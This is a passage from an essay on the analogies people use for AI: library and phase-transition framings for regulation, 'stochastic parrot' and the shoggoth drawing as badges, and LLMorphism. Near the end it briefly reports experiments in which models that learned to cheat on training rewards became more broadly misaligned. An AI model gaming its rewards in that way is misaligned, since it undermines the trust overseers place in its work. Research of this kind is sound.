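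Kelling, a criminal justice scholar, describes a more specific case. A serial rapist attacked 11 girls over 15 months while the police withheld information that could have protected some of them, because they were using it to set traps. Kelling thought the police had become so absorbed in hunting a criminal that they neglected to warn the community, and he wrote that the girls were victims "not only of a rapist, but of a metaphor". His explanation is plausible, but he offered it after the event, and the police might have withheld the information without thinking of themselves as hunters.

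People already use analogies to argue about AI in public. *On the Dangers of Overused AI Metaphors*, an essay in the AI newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, describes people who compare supporters of regulation to the Luddites. Others argue that because earlier technologies eventually created more jobs than they destroyed, AI will too. As with Reid's inhabited planets, the conclusion depends on why the earlier cases turned out as they did. If jobs grew because machines left many tasks to people, that history is weaker evidence about a technology that may take over those tasks too.

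Courts use analogies too. The Munich judges, for example, compared a music model to MP3 and JPEG files. But a legislature has to choose a rule for future systems before it has any song or output to examine. It might, for example, want to prevent new models from helping people break into computers. The table shows how it could approach that problem under two of the framings discussed earlier.

| | The model as a library | The model as a system close to a phase transition |
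|---|---|---|
| Source of the danger | Texts that explain attacks | Abilities that appear abruptly in larger models |
| Rule that seems natural | Remove the texts and control who may use the model | Test every model above a certain size |
| What the rule misses | Skills gained from reward training on code | Abilities gained without any growth in size |

The library rule has some value, because a model can't recite a manual that was never in its training data. But reward training can teach a model to find faults in programs even if its data included no manuals on attacks, because repairing a program takes much the same skill. The size rule would miss improvements from post-training. If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI reused one base model, a rule based on that model's size would have treated o1 and GPT-5 alike.

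A better rule would require tests after any substantial training or new access to tools, whatever the model's size. That rule follows from how developers build these products, and legislators could arrive at it without either analogy. The analogies are still useful for finding questions to ask, such as what the training data contains and whether tests on small models are enough.

It is uncertain whether legislators would follow either framing. Participants in the crime experiments spent a few minutes on an invented city, whereas legislators can take months and will hear from groups with rival analogies. In one of the 2013 experiments, people who compared the beast and virus metaphors side by side could work out which policies each favoured. A committee could do the same with analogies for AI, but the experiment did not show that working this out protects people from being influenced.

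### From argument to badge

People also use analogies to show which side they are on. The Algorithmic Bridge essayist leans towards the parrot side and at first found "stochastic parrot" illuminating, because it captured the idea that a model's words have no intention behind them. But after seeing the phrase everywhere for two years, the essayist thought it had become a symbol, "like a flag", that mainly showed an author's allegiance.

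The essay makes the same criticism of the claim that human brains are prediction machines too. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, turned the parrot phrase into a joke about people, and Bender answered that "you are not a parrot and a chatbot is not a human". Neither remark offers evidence about how a model works. But the essay is one person's impression and doesn't measure how people use the phrase.

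A reader can often tell the two uses apart by asking what would change the speaker's mind. Someone making an argument could name a finding, such as a network correctly continuing sequences unlike any in its training data, while someone using the phrase as a badge may have no answer or redefine "parrot" after each new result.

The shoggoth drawing, which shows a monster behind a smiling mask, has a better documented history. In *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, Goujon and Ricci traced the comparison through forums, press articles and 1,271 posts on X (formerly Twitter). In 2015, a Reddit user saw a picture of merged animals and eyes made by a Google image program and asked whether the program had created a shoggoth. The comparison was then only about how the picture looked.

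The drawing appeared on 31 December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release. It was a reply to a post claiming that GPT-3 was a mirror, and that people had modified it because they couldn't accept the truth. In that exchange, the monster represented what humanity had put into the training data. The strong shoggoth view discussed earlier, in which the network has alien goals, is almost the opposite reading of the same image.

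The drawing relied on Lovecraft and on abbreviations for training methods, so outsiders could understand little of it. Goujon and Ricci call it a shibboleth, a sign by which members of a group recognise one another. It spread quickly from February 2023, and enthusiasts put it on mugs, stickers and soft toys. In that period, it served as much to show that someone belonged to a community as to explain a model.

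But the drawing also became a teaching aid. In a version from early February 2023, labels connected the creature's huge mouth to pre-training, a human face to training on examples, and the smiley to training on human preferences. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, used it to explain these stages in a series of posts with nearly 700,000 views. The labels made that part of the analogy easy to check against how developers train models, but they were not evidence for the more frightening idea that the network has goals of its own.

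### People as language models

Some people have applied these images to themselves. In a January 2023 post about janus's essay on simulators, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote that humans and GPT models are both "prediction engines fine-tuned with RLHF", meaning trained on human feedback. Goujon and Ricci describe shy and neurodivergent people who see their learned manners as a mask, like the smiley on the shoggoth.

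Capraro uses "LLMorphism" for the mistaken belief that human thought works like a large language model. It is a special case of what an older word, "mechanomorphism", describes: treating people as machines. He thinks the belief could spread because people normally take fluent language as a sign of a mind. Once a machine can produce fluent language too, they may reverse that inference and conclude that their own minds work as the machine does.

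The conclusion doesn't follow, because similar output can come from different processes. Capraro adds that people have bodies, feelings and responsibilities that affect what they say, and that much of their thinking isn't in words.

He also expects the vocabulary to make the idea more appealing. People who talk about prompts, hallucinations and training data at work may start using the same words for their own memories and mistakes. People also modeled the mind on earlier technologies, from hydraulic machines to computers.

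That history and the research on analogy make the proposal plausible, but they don't test it. Capraro says there is no direct evidence yet of how common LLMorphism is or what effects it has, so the harms he describes are hypotheses. For example, employers might see their staff as replaceable producers of text, and teachers might accept a fluent answer as proof of understanding. A doctor might give too much weight to a fluent patient's words and miss visible signs that the patient is getting worse.

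Capraro suggests that people who use language models often may be more inclined to think they resemble the models, but that technical knowledge could make the differences more obvious. Nurses and therapists may resist the comparison because their work depends heavily on the body and on relationships. He proposes experiments that vary people's exposure to language models and measure how those people describe human thought.

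The questionnaire in such experiments would have to distinguish people who believe that human thought is nothing more than predicting words from people who believe that prediction is only part of it. Capraro accepts that people predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned, and he cites studies in which next-word prediction partly accounts for the brain's responses to language. Someone who agrees with those findings isn't necessarily biased, and a poorly designed questionnaire would count them as if they were.

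Freire and colleagues also think that seeing a machine as a person can lead people to think of humans as machines. They point out that ordinary grammar encourages people to see the program as a person, because "ChatGPT says" makes it the subject of a verb that normally takes a speaker. Readers will see sentences like that every day, far more often than they see comparisons to a library or a parrot.

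### When descriptions become training data

Developers may also train later models on what people write about AI. If the persona selection model is right, descriptions of AI systems in that text help determine what kind of character the Assistant is. Even if only one token in ten thousand described AI, a training set of 15 trillion tokens would contain 1.5 billion tokens about it.

In the experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues described earlier, documents chosen for their effect kept models that learned to cheat from becoming misaligned more broadly. This does not show that an essay about parrots or monsters changes a commercial model. Public writing about AI contains many conflicting descriptions, and strong rewards in post-training could outweigh whatever a model had learned from them. To measure the effect of an analogy, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on different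 descriptions of AI and compare their behaviour before and after post-training.
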